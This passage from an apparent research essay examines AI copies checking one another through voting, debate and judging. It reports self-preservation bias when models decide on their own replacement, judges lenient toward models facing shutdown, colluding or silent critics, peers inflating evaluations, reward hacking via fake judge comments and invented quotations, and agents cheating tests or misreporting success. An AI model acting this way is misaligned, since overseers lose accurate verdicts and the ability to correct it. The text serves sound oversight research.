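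Letting the judges discuss the debate didn't help either, and requiring them to agree on a verdict lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, the researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases. That rule could account for much of the fall.

Judges conform when they discuss a debate, as copies do in discussions without one. In panels of three that were free to disagree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges switched to the majority's answer.

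Minority judges also seemed to give way more often when they were right. In panels of three, they gave up their answer 25.8% of the time when it was right and 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Low confidence doesn't explain it, since in panels of three the minority judges who were right were more confident than those who were wrong. Judges may hold on to an assigned false belief more firmly than to a true one.

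In panels drawn from five different models, the pattern reversed, and minority judges were more likely to switch if they held the false belief. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. Those judges also had different invented personalities, with traits such as a religion and a political party, so it isn't certain that using different models caused these results.

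### What to measure first

Before paying for a debate, anyone planning one should take a set of proposed answers already known to be right or wrong and measure three things:

- how well the judge labels the answers alone;
- how well the critic labels them alone;
- how well the judge labels them after reading a single critique.

Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the first two measurements on a small sample of the questions the system will face, and using debate only where the critic does better than the judge. The third measurement shows whether the judge can use that advantage. If the critic is better but the judge doesn't improve, more speeches are unlikely to help. The judge may need instructions to name and carry out the check that would best distinguish the two positions. If the critic and judge do equally well, the critic needs something the judge lacks, such as other documents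 or the ability to run code.

The judge may also do no better with a critique than the critic does alone. Using the critic's verdict directly would then make sense because it takes less computation, unless the judge is needed because the critic isn't trusted. When copies of the same model fill all the roles, the judge should also get a second attempt without a critique, to separate the benefit of the criticism from the benefit of extra computation.

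These experiments need large samples. With 120 puzzles, the likely range for Gemini's gain was 6 to 23 points, and even with nearly 1,000 programming problems, the researchers could easily have missed a gain of three points.

The answers to the test questions need checking as well. In an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers, debate seemed to make a judge accept 90% of wrong programs, compared with 30% when it saw the answer alone. They traced this to faults in the test set. One task asked for as many dates as there were days in a range, counting both the first and last day. The range 1 to 10 January should therefore have given ten dates, but the test counted nine as correct. An AI-assisted review found problems in 57% of the 1,140 tasks. On those tasks, a judge could be marked wrong for accepting a sound argument.

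## Conflicts of interest between copies

A copy has a conflict of interest when it could give a better verdict but a reward or an aim inclines it to give a worse one. A critic that lets a wrong answer through may instead have missed the mistake, as critics often did in the debate experiments. Copies can share an error like this without having any motive to do so.

A motive here means only that a copy's verdict depends on the consequences of giving it, and it need not involve feelings. We can distinguish a conflict of interest from a mistake by keeping the evidence the same and changing the consequences. A copy that is merely mistaken about the cod will give the same answer whatever the consequences, but one that blames overfishing only when the agency would replace it for saying anything else has a conflict of interest.

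Three conflicts can arise when copies settle a disagreement:

- a copy earns its reward for winning, whether or not it is right;
- a judge's later use or training depends on its verdict;
- the copies share an aim that the truth would hinder.

### Rewards for winning

Debate deliberately creates a conflict between winning and telling the truth, and relies on each copy's opponent to limit the harm. The conflict does more harm when nobody has a reason to respond. Suppose the agency gives a critic 1 point for every objection the judge accepts. If the report is sound and the judge accepts one invented objection in ten, each invented objection earns the critic 0.1 points on average. If the agency also deducted half a point for every rejected objection, inventing objections would gain points on average only if the judge accepted more than a third of them. But the deduction would also discourage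 true objections that the judge might not understand.

### A judge with something at stake

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested how models decide about their own replacement. They gave 23 models the test scores of an installed AI system and a proposed replacement that scored up to five points higher on average. Each model decided whether to switch in 1,000 such cases, judging each case once in the role of the installed system and once in the role of the replacement.

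The scores were the same both times, so a model that overestimated the cost of switching should have made the same mistake in both roles. Instead, 13 of the 23 models reversed themselves in their own favour more than 40% of the time, recommending the old system when they played the old system and the new one when they played the new one. The rate was 61% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that chose at random would reverse in its own favour 25% of the time, so the lower rates are weak evidence of bias by themselves. But a random model would also reverse against itself 25% of the time, and the researchers report that such reversals were extremely rare.

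The models also judged the cases as outside evaluators. Their decisions as the replacement mostly matched these neutral judgments, but the most biased models often decided differently as the installed system. Most of the bias therefore came from resisting replacement.

When copies judge one another, it matters whether the judge treats a related model as an extension of itself. Telling Qwen3-30B that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered its reversal rate from 77% to 68%. In another test using real models' names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement 89% of the time but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted almost any replacement, even models with lower scores than its own, so its low reversal rate may reflect deference more than good judgment.

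The prompt assigned these roles, and nothing happened to the models afterwards. A model told that it is the installed system may be playing a role when it argues for that system. Migliarini and colleagues say their measure captures choices, not the motivations behind them. The bias is a problem for an agency relying on the verdict, whatever its cause, and the remedy is to avoid telling the judge how the verdict will affect it.

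Judges can also respond to the consequences for the model they are judging. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, had three older models label 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. They then told the judge, in one added sentence, either that low scores would lead to the retraining or shutdown of the model that wrote the responses, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest change came from a version of DeepSeek-R1 judging subtly harmful responses. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe without the added sentence and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to release.

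In 58 of the 72 comparisons, the judges became more lenient or did not change. The tendency is consistent, but the comparisons reuse the same responses and judges, so they are not independent evidence. It's less clear that the judges were trying to protect the other model. If they were, the threat of shutdown should have had the largest effect, but on the subtly harmful responses all three judges shifted less for shutdown than for retraining. Any mention of consequences may make these judges more lenient.

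### When silence pays

The third conflict, a shared aim, can make a procedure fail even when the critic is good at finding mistakes. Suppose a model's training has left it favouring strict limits on fishing. One copy writes a report blaming overfishing, and another copy, acting as critic, notices that the report uses catch figures from the wrong bay. The critic has a reason not to report the error, because the agency will impose the limits if the error goes uncorrected.

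The critic earns 1 if it exposes the flaw and the judge accepts its objection. Both copies value the flaw's passing at *v*, on the same scale as the reward. Let *a* be the probability that the judge accepts the objection. If the judge rejects it, the flaw passes anyway. The critic's two choices are then worth

expose: *a* + (1 − *a*)*v*

stay silent: *v*

Exposing the flaw is worth *a*(1 − *v*) more to the critic than silence, so the critic gains from exposing it only if *v* is below 1. The judge's ability affects how much the critic gains or loses but not which choice is better. If *v* is 2, a better judge gives the critic a stronger reason to stay silent, because silence is worth 2, while exposure is worth 1.9 with a judge that accepts 10% of true objections and 1.2 with one that accepts 80%.

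The result depends on several assumptions:

- the critic has found the flaw and knows that it is one;
- the flaw is certain to pass if the critic says nothing;
- a rejected objection costs the critic nothing;
- the critic adds the reward and *v* together and picks the larger total.

Changing the second assumption helps the agency. Suppose an independent checker would catch the flaw with probability *s*, whatever the critic does. Silence is then worth (1 − *s*)*v* to the critic, who does better by exposing the flaw as long as *v* is below 1/(1 − *s*). A checker that catches half of such flaws raises this limit from 1 to 2, and one that catches 90% raises it to 10.

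Dropping the third assumption has the opposite effect. If each rejected objection costs the critic *c*, exposure pays only if

*v* < 1 − *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

and the judge's ability now matters. With a deduction of half a point, the limit is 0.94 for a judge that accepts 90% of true objections, 0.5 for one that accepts half, and zero for one that accepts a third. A deduction meant to stop invented objections can therefore silence a critic that has only a weak interest in the flaw.

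Opposed rewards raise the limit on *v*. In a debate where the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1, a critic that stays silent loses the debate, so silence yields *v* − 1. Exposing the flaw yields *a*(2 − *v*) more than silence, so the critic does better by exposing it whenever *v* is below 2. The debate rewards still add up to zero, but the debaters' interests are no longer fully opposed, because each also gains *v* if the flaw passes.

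The agency could offer a larger reward, since a critic that earns *R* for a successful objection will speak up if *v* is below *R*. However, nobody knows how to measure *v* for a real model, and a larger reward also gives the critic more reason to invent objections.

### Can designers prevent collusion?

Some researchers expect capable AI systems to collude whenever they could all gain by it, which would make it pointless to have one check another. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued against this in 2022 and restates his case in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He claims only that some arrangements of systems resist collusion, so an example of an arrangement that fails doesn't refute him. He lists six conditions that make collusion harder, and a procedure run with copies meets some of them better than others:

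| Condition that hinders collusion | Copies checking one another |
|---|---|
| Many systems have to take part | Often only an author, a critic and a judge |
| One defector can spoil it | Yes, if one accepted objection sinks the answer |
| The systems differ in history and objectives | Same parameters, though their rewards can differ |
| They can communicate only through limited channels | Yes, if the developer keeps their contexts separate |
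| Each makes a single decision | Yes, if every copy starts afresh |
| They lack shared knowledge of their situation | Only partly, since all learned the same things in training |

Drexler's case depends heavily on diversity. He wants different systems to propose answers, criticise them and check them, so that any one critic can disrupt a deception. Copies are the hardest case for his argument. Someone could accept it for a large group of different systems and still expect very capable copies to collude in a two-sided debate.

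One reply is that copies share parameters, so a copy that wants to know what another would do can consider what it is inclined to do itself. Keeping people apart helps prevent conspiracies because conspirators usually have to talk. Keeping copies in separate contexts stops them from passing on new information, such as which figures the author falsified, but it doesn't stop them from following a policy that each would arrive at independently.

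Another objection is that if training has given one copy a hidden aim, it has given every copy the same aim, so there may be no defector to find. Different models are less likely to share a hidden aim, but developers train them on much of the same text and often with similar methods.

Both replies hold only if the copies have a particular kind of aim. Two copies can have goals worded the same way and still be rivals, as when each wants its own answer to win and only one can. A shared aim leads to collusion only if it concerns an outcome, such as strict limits on fishing, that all the copies would count as a success and value more than the reward for exposing a flaw.

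Drexler's argument also needs an assumption about goals, though a weaker one. At least one system that can find the flaw must prefer to expose it, either because it cares more about its reward than about the shared aim or because it doesn't have that aim. A model with no aims beyond its current task would be enough.

### Reasoning about what one's copies will do

So far, the critic has gained from silence only when *v* was above 1. A critic that expects its copies to choose as it does may stay silent at a lower *v*. Suppose two copies act as critics and both find the flaw. If both report it, they split the reward. The judge always accepts a true objection, and *v* is 0.7. The table shows what one critic gets.

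| | The other reports | The other stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| It reports | 0.5 | 1 |
| It stays silent | 0 | 0.7 |

If a critic takes the other's choice as given, it does better by reporting, whatever the other does. But if it reasons that an identical copy with the same information will make the same choice, it stays silent, because both get 0.7 if they stay silent and only 0.5 if they report. With *n* critics splitting the reward, a critic that reasons this way stays silent whenever *v* is above 1/*n*. Adding more copies as critics would lower this threshold and make the problem worse.

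Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. They have long disagreed about whether it is rational to treat a copy's choice as tied to one's own when neither choice causes the other. People overseeing AI mainly need to know whether models do reason this way.

Silence can be the better choice even if the copies don't match perfectly. If the other copy makes the same choice with probability *m*, reporting is worth 1 − *m*/2 and silence is worth 0.7*m*, so silence is better when *m* is above 0.83. Randomness in sampling could easily push *m* below that for real copies, and so could giving them different documents or instructions. This offers some support for Drexler's view that designers can make collusion fragile.

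*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested whether models cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when they learn how similar the other player is to them. They sometimes do, depending on the similarity measure. When the similarity score compared two models' answers to Humanity's Last Exam, the answers differed so much that the models almost always defected. On questions about values, similarity scores ranged from 62% to 99%. Models also tended to rate themselves as more similar to another player than a comparison of their answers suggested, especially after reading its explanations.

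Information about similarity can change how models play. But the researchers supplied the score in the prompt, whereas a critic reading a report would have to work out for itself that the author was a copy and that this mattered. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) also cites work by Tewolde and colleagues, in which current models mostly defected unless they had a mechanism such as a contract.

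### Regard for the same model family

Copies might also protect one another without calculating anything. Cassel and colleagues studied what they call welfare regard, a tendency to consider, for another model's sake, how one's actions might help or harm it. They put five models in seven work settings where each could, for example, comfort another agent or give up computing time so the other agent could finish its task. Claude Opus 4.8 showed welfare regard in 38% of cases on average, and the other four models in 27% to 32%.

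Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own family, while Grok 4.3 showed less for other Grok models. Averaged over the settings, the differences were at most 13 points, but they were much larger in one setting, where Claude decided whether to share resources with a coworker. The researchers varied the coworker's label independently of the model behind it. Claude shared 51% of the time with GPT-5.5 labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but only 15% of the time with Opus labelled as GPT-5.5.

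Claude was responding to the name, not to anything it recognised in the other model's behaviour. It mostly justified sharing as efficient and refusing as a need to focus on its own task, without mentioning the label. Hiding the author's name from the judge, as the agency already does, should therefore remove much of this bias.

In the setting that most resembled oversight, Claude reviewed conversations between agents and could intervene when one was hostile to another. Its preference for its own family in that setting disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. They say they haven't established any link between welfare regard and collusion. A copy that is kind to its relatives might hide their mistakes or help them by pointing the mistakes out.

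In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026), groups of 9 to 25 agents from up to five model families had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. When the agents could see each other's families, they split into factions by family, and the share of groups that succeeded fell from 96% to 81%. Factions also formed when the researchers shuffled the labels so they no longer matched the agents' real models, or replaced the family names with colours.

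Without labels, copies showed almost no tendency to side together, even though they had some chance to recognise one another by the style of their written messages. On a scale from 0 (groupings are unrelated to model family) to 1 (groupings match it exactly), unlabelled groups scored 0.02 to 0.08. However, Del Giudice and colleagues chose games in which no decision was better than another, so the agents had no truth to hide and no shared aim to protect.

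The effect of a group label also depends on whether agents can keep points for themselves. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, assigned agents to arbitrary groups and had them divide ten points. When an agent could only divide the points between two others, the label alone typically produced about 6 points of favouritism among the models that responded to it. When agents could keep points for themselves, that fell to about 2. Watching group members favour one another over ten rounds then had a larger effect, about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of 15 OpenAI models. Agents that instead saw their group favour the other group also favoured the other group.

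Three of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, split the points almost evenly after ten rounds of live play. But Astra showed favouritism when Chen gave it an invented history of groups favouring themselves. A model may favour its own family more strongly than a group defined by colour or shape, so these results don't rule out the family bias that Cassel and colleagues found. The results suggest that a copy acting as judge should start without a record of how other copies have treated one another.

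Cassel and colleagues describe a study by Potter and colleagues in which all eight models tested acted to save another model from shutdown, in some cases by inflating its evaluation. They also cite an Anthropic report in which groups of Claude agents colluded "almost immediately" when they had a private channel, but sabotaged one another when their objectives conflicted. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether concern for one another's welfare was the reason.

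The work by Potter and colleagues is most relevant to judging, because an inflated evaluation is a false verdict. But a model that acts to prevent a shutdown is in a different position from a critic that shares an aim with a report's author and could earn a reward for exposing the wrong catch figures it has found there. A critic that says nothing may also have missed the flaw. To tell whether it missed the flaw or chose not to report it, researchers would first have to show that the critic reports the flaw when nothing depends on it, and then test whether it still does when the flaw serves an aim it shares with the author.

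## Training a model on its copies' verdicts

So far, a wrong verdict has given the fisheries agency one wrong answer. If a developer uses verdicts as rewards in training, the same mistake changes the model's parameters. Every later copy inherits the change, including the copies that vote or judge in the next round.

### How training repeats a mistake

The method is a form of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely:

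1. The model answers each question several times.
2. A vote or a judge returns a verdict on the answers.
3. Software gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it matches the verdict and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Software adjusts the parameters so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely.
5. The updated model starts again at step 1.

In the discussion of voting, the model's most common answer to the long sum was the right total, at 40%, but its most common answer to the trick question was a tempting wrong one, at 50%. This example assumes that the most probable answer always wins the vote and that each update doubles that answer's odds. On the trick question, the odds of the tempting answer therefore go from 1:1 to 2:1 to 4:1, and so on. In the table, accuracy is the chance that a single answer is right, and reward is the share of answers that match the vote.

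| Updates | Long sum right | Trick question right | Average accuracy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 35% | 45% |
| 1 | 57% | 20% | 39% | 62% |
| 2 | 73% | 12% | 42% | 76% |
| 3 | 84% | 7% | 45% | 87% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% | 49% | 96% |

The reward more than doubles while accuracy rises by 14 points. Before training, half the copies disagree with the wrong answer to the trick question, and that split would warn anyone who looked at it. After five updates, 97% of the copies give the wrong answer.

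### Majority votes as rewards

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on the test questions themselves, without the answers, a method they call test-time reinforcement learning. The model answered each question 64 times, the most common answer became the label, and 32 of the answers were used to update the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but fell from 29.1% to 27.7% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test. Other models often improve too. In Mehrish and Vascon (2026), *CoRE*, majority-vote rewards raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points over 42 combinations of model and test.

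Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved only 26% of the easiest problems in MATH-500 but 36% of the medium ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, not far below the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens, and 71% were right. The model may have already known how to solve many of these problems but failed to finish with a readable answer.

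Unlike training in the invented example, real training can do better than the vote it starts from, because an update prompted by one question also changes the model's answers to others. This may turn a wrong majority into a right one. In one experiment, single answers from the trained model beat the original model's majority vote by more than 20 points.

Zuo and colleagues also explain why training can succeed when most of the labels are wrong. Suppose the right answer is 25 and eight copies answer 40, 40, 30, 12, 18, 7, 9 and 50. The vote wrongly makes 40 the label, but the six copies that gave other answers still correctly receive zero reward. On AIME 2024, only 37% of the labels were right at the start, compared with 92% of the rewards. But on the 63% of questions with wrong labels, only wrong answers earned a reward.

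*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards that a model can derive from its own output, including votes and measures of confidence. With every reward, accuracy rose at first but fell as training continued. The researchers theorise that each reward pushes the model further towards answers it already preferred, which helps only if those preferences were mostly right. The timing of the decline depended more on the model's initial preferences than on engineering choices. Training on small sets of questions avoided collapse, even when all the initial preferences were wrong.

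Average accuracy can also hide declines on individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked three small models' accuracy on each question during training. Across two mathematics tests, the models became less accurate on 21.6% of the questions and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't solve before. The weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got worse on 54% of MATH-500 while its average accuracy rose from 44% to 52%. Many of those declines must have been small, or the gains on other questions must have been large.

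Lin and colleagues call the headline gains largely an "illusion of learning". That seems too harsh for their strongest model, Qwen3-4B, which got worse on under 1% of MATH-500 problems while its overall score rose from 53% to 89%. A model that used to solve a problem half the time and now solves it every time is more useful, even if it has learned nothing new.

On the MATH-500 questions that Llama ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the right answer got about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. After that, it rarely regained its share.

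When a wrong answer is the most probable one, drawing more samples makes it more likely to win the vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, therefore focus on questions where the vote is split and update the model more cautiously on them. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 tests. It can't help when most copies confidently agree on a wrong answer, because such a vote looks reliable.

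### A judge's verdicts as rewards

Votes need answers that software can match, so they can't easily reward a long report on the cod. A judge can, and developers call this training on AI feedback. The reward then measures how often the judge accepts the model's answers. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *t* the share of right answers that the judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The average reward is

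*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*

Suppose 60% of the answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The reward is 0.66. If training raises accuracy to 70%, the reward rises to 0.72. If training instead makes wrong answers more convincing, so that the judge accepts 45% of them, the reward also rises to 0.72, so nobody can distinguish the two cases by looking only at the reward.

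The second case is judge hacking, which can happen when a model learns from its own copies. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer grade-school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train on the results. After two rounds, the judge's acceptance rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had gone from 21% to 20%. Accuracy was low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning first. The gap between acceptance and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model leaves less room for hacking. When the models could reason first, they started out right 76% to 88% of the time, and the gap was only 9 to 13 points.

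Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted many of the wrong answers. A panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did, accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the last round of training and 55% after it.

Making the judge solve the problem before it used the proposed answer did work, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to 1% in Zhou's tests. However, the judge could solve about 93% of the problems that the model in training had got wrong, probably because the judge was allowed to reason. On the cod question, a judge that answered first would add one more opinion, then reject any report that disagreed with its own.

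### Training with a critic

A critic might keep the judge accurate by pointing out mistakes the judge would otherwise reward. The earlier debate experiments involved no training, so they couldn't show whether this lasts once a model is learning to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), using a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

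One copy of the model, Alice, solved a competition mathematics problem. Another copy, Bob, criticised the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, then judged whether Alice's final answer was right. Both copies reasoned in private first, and the judge saw only what they chose to present. The researchers sampled the judge eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. Training updated the parameters that Alice and Bob shared, but not the judge's.

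For comparison, the researchers also trained a model as Alice alone, with no Bob, and another with the true answers as rewards. They used the true answers in the other runs only to measure progress. Accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked at these levels:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
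| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge in place of the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the later stages of training more important than the two-point difference at the peak. Without the critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less related to the truth. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer and the solver kept its peak accuracy. A method that maintains peak accuracy is valuable because, on a task with no answer key, a developer wouldn't know when to stop training.

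Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments in her solutions that pretended to come from the judge or from Bob. These comments appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob present, Alice didn't develop this habit, though she still took shortcuts.

Bob's behaviour was less encouraging. His default instructions were to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did. Later he rarely conceded, because his reward was higher when Alice lost. Some of his objections exposed real gaps, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. The reward could also override a harmful instruction. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers, training brought her back to about the same peak accuracy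 as before. This is a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is probably easier to override than an aim from earlier training.

Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this figure is too confident because their analysis treats repeated answers to the same problem as independent. The results pool four runs with Bob and three without, and only one run used true answers. Training with Bob also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions. Slower learning alone might delay judge hacking, so some of the judge's apparent resilience may not be due to the critic.

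Word limits were essential. In early runs without them, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think hacking the judge is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. But the limits also prevent Bob from fully explaining a subtle error.

The critic helped on mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, but its effect on questions like the one about the cod is unknown. The judge was also a different model from the debaters. A judge with the same parameters as the debaters might be harder to fool if it were more capable than Flash Lite, or easier to fool if it shared the debaters' errors.

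### Critics that mislead the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. They trained a Qwen3-30B model on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution in the first and call it wrong in the second, when the solver could no longer reply.

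Accuracy could still improve because a solver with the right answer did somewhat better than one with a wrong answer, even when it lost most of the time. A developer who wanted only better first answers might accept this, but it would be a poor choice for one who also needed the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to trust.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the problems in this experiment were too easy for the model, which led Wells and colleagues to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens. But the two sets of results may be similar, since Kenton's critics also beat the judge when their writing had no length limit.

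In a further test, Kenton and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the judge. When they stopped it from reasoning privately and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted his claims. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the judge's verdicts more reliable, and her accuracy rose nearly to the level reached by training with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. A rebuttal had not helped with the stronger judge or in the experiments without training.

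The evidence is mixed on whether the critic has to be trained. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues found that critics that didn't learn alongside Alice were no better than no critic. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by picking the most successful of many attempts and found that improving the critic added little. It is also unclear whether critics help by exposing errors. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters on reading questions and found that explicit refutation didn't seem to affect the judge's decisions.

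### How fast a judge fails

One explanation for judge hacking is that the model in training becomes more capable than its judge. Another is that the judge has weaknesses from the start, and their size determines how quickly the model finds them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to distinguish these explanations by training two small Qwen models against eight judges in 12 combinations. Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction.

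The judges read solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and answered yes or no, without reasoning. The share of solutions they accepted rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it, but accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points on average. When the smallest judge, OLMo-2-1B, trained the smaller model, acceptance rose from 62% to 100% while accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Rewarding correct answers instead of accepted ones raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges' verdicts had limited that model's gains. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it might not have improved much with any judge.

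Most of the wrong answers that the judges accepted looked like ordinary work. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model worked out each number correctly and then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge with seven billion parameters, nearly five times as many as the model had, accepted it.

Judges that could better tell right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less in the end. Size was a poor guide across model families. Here is how often three judges of similar size accepted the smaller model's wrong answers:

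| Judge | Before training | After 101–150 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

In one comparison that Wang had chosen in advance, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, although one would expect it to last longer if the gap in ability determined the timing. With only 12 combinations, Wang can't formally rule that explanation out. Nearly all the judges were also at least as large as the models they judged, so the study provides little evidence about models that have become more capable than their judges, the case that concerned Kenton and colleagues.

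### What to monitor

The safest check uses a set of questions with known answers that are kept out of training and an answer key that the judge never sees. At regular intervals, the developer should use these questions to measure the model's accuracy and the rates at which the judge accepts right answers (*t*) and wrong answers (*f*). If *f* rises, wrong answers are becoming more convincing. If *t* falls, a critic may be persuading the judge to reject right answers.

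The questions need to be new to the model, and one of the measurements should be at temperature zero. In two of Wang's combinations, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 13 and 23 points in 50 updates, while accuracy at temperature zero hardly changed. The models had mostly learned to give the answers they already favoured more often. The developer should also track results on individual questions, so that gains on some don't hide losses on others.

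Some warning signs don't require known answers. Lin and colleagues recommend tracking the flip rate, the share of questions whose majority answer changes from one update to the next. It rises while the copies are split between answers, then falls as they settle on one, often before accuracy visibly drops. Because it also falls when the copies settle on right answers, a fall is a reason to look closely but doesn't identify what has gone wrong. Other reasons to stop and read the transcripts are shorter assessments from the judge and solutions that contain remarks addressed to the judge.

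The reward is an especially poor guide in debate. Alice's and Bob's rewards always add up to 1 before any penalties, so their average stays at one half whether both are improving or both are learning to deceive the judge. Alice's own reward shows only whether she is winning. In Kenton's experiments, it could also look good on new problems for the wrong reason, since skill at persuading the judge carried over to them more easily than skill at mathematics. Perhaps this is because a debater can exploit the same weakness in a judge on every question.

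A developer should save the model's parameters regularly during training. If *f* starts to rise, going back to an earlier version is better than continuing to train with a stricter judge, because the model has already learned to make errors that the stricter judge may also miss.

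## Checking a procedure when there is no answer key

A developer can catch judge hacking only with questions that have known answers. Open questions in research, forecasting and philosophy have no known answers when people have to act on them, and some never will. One of the most ambitious plans for AI would rely on copies to settle such questions.

### How shared errors could make a dangerous model look safe

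Under one plan, AI agents would do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Copies of one model would gather evidence that the next model is safe, copies of that model would do the same for its successor, and so on. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead people to release a dangerous model they believe is safe. They argue that this could happen even if no agent is scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, helped propose debate.

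It starts from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which people's judgment is systematically wrong. Alignment research has many such tasks. Nobody can safely release a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so researchers use substitutes, such as tests of honesty. Someone then has to judge how well the results predict the model's behaviour elsewhere. If people judge this badly, an agent that learns from their approval will learn their mistakes.

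Errors can also enter when someone combines results that are individually sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all rely on one theory of how AI agents behave. To put invented numbers on this, suppose scheming starts out as likely as not, and each paper favours "not scheming" by 2 to 1. If the papers are independent, together they favour it by 1,024 to 1, which leaves a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory is false and the papers therefore show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

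0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about fifty times higher. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would still leave it at 5%. Bowkis and colleagues say that debate has no good solution to this problem, which is separate from that of obfuscated arguments. A debate can break a safety assessment into smaller claims, but someone still has to recombine claims whose errors are linked.

Human research has shared errors too. Physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' errors to be harder to find. Training on approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a test file "scheming_test.py" where the model being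 tested can read the name. And people may not get to correct a false safety assessment later, the way physicists corrected their belief in the aether, because the model would already be in use.

So far this has mostly been argued rather than shown. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claims success 29% of the time. These figures show that agents produce misleading work, but they cover only cases that someone caught. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

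### Research that people can test

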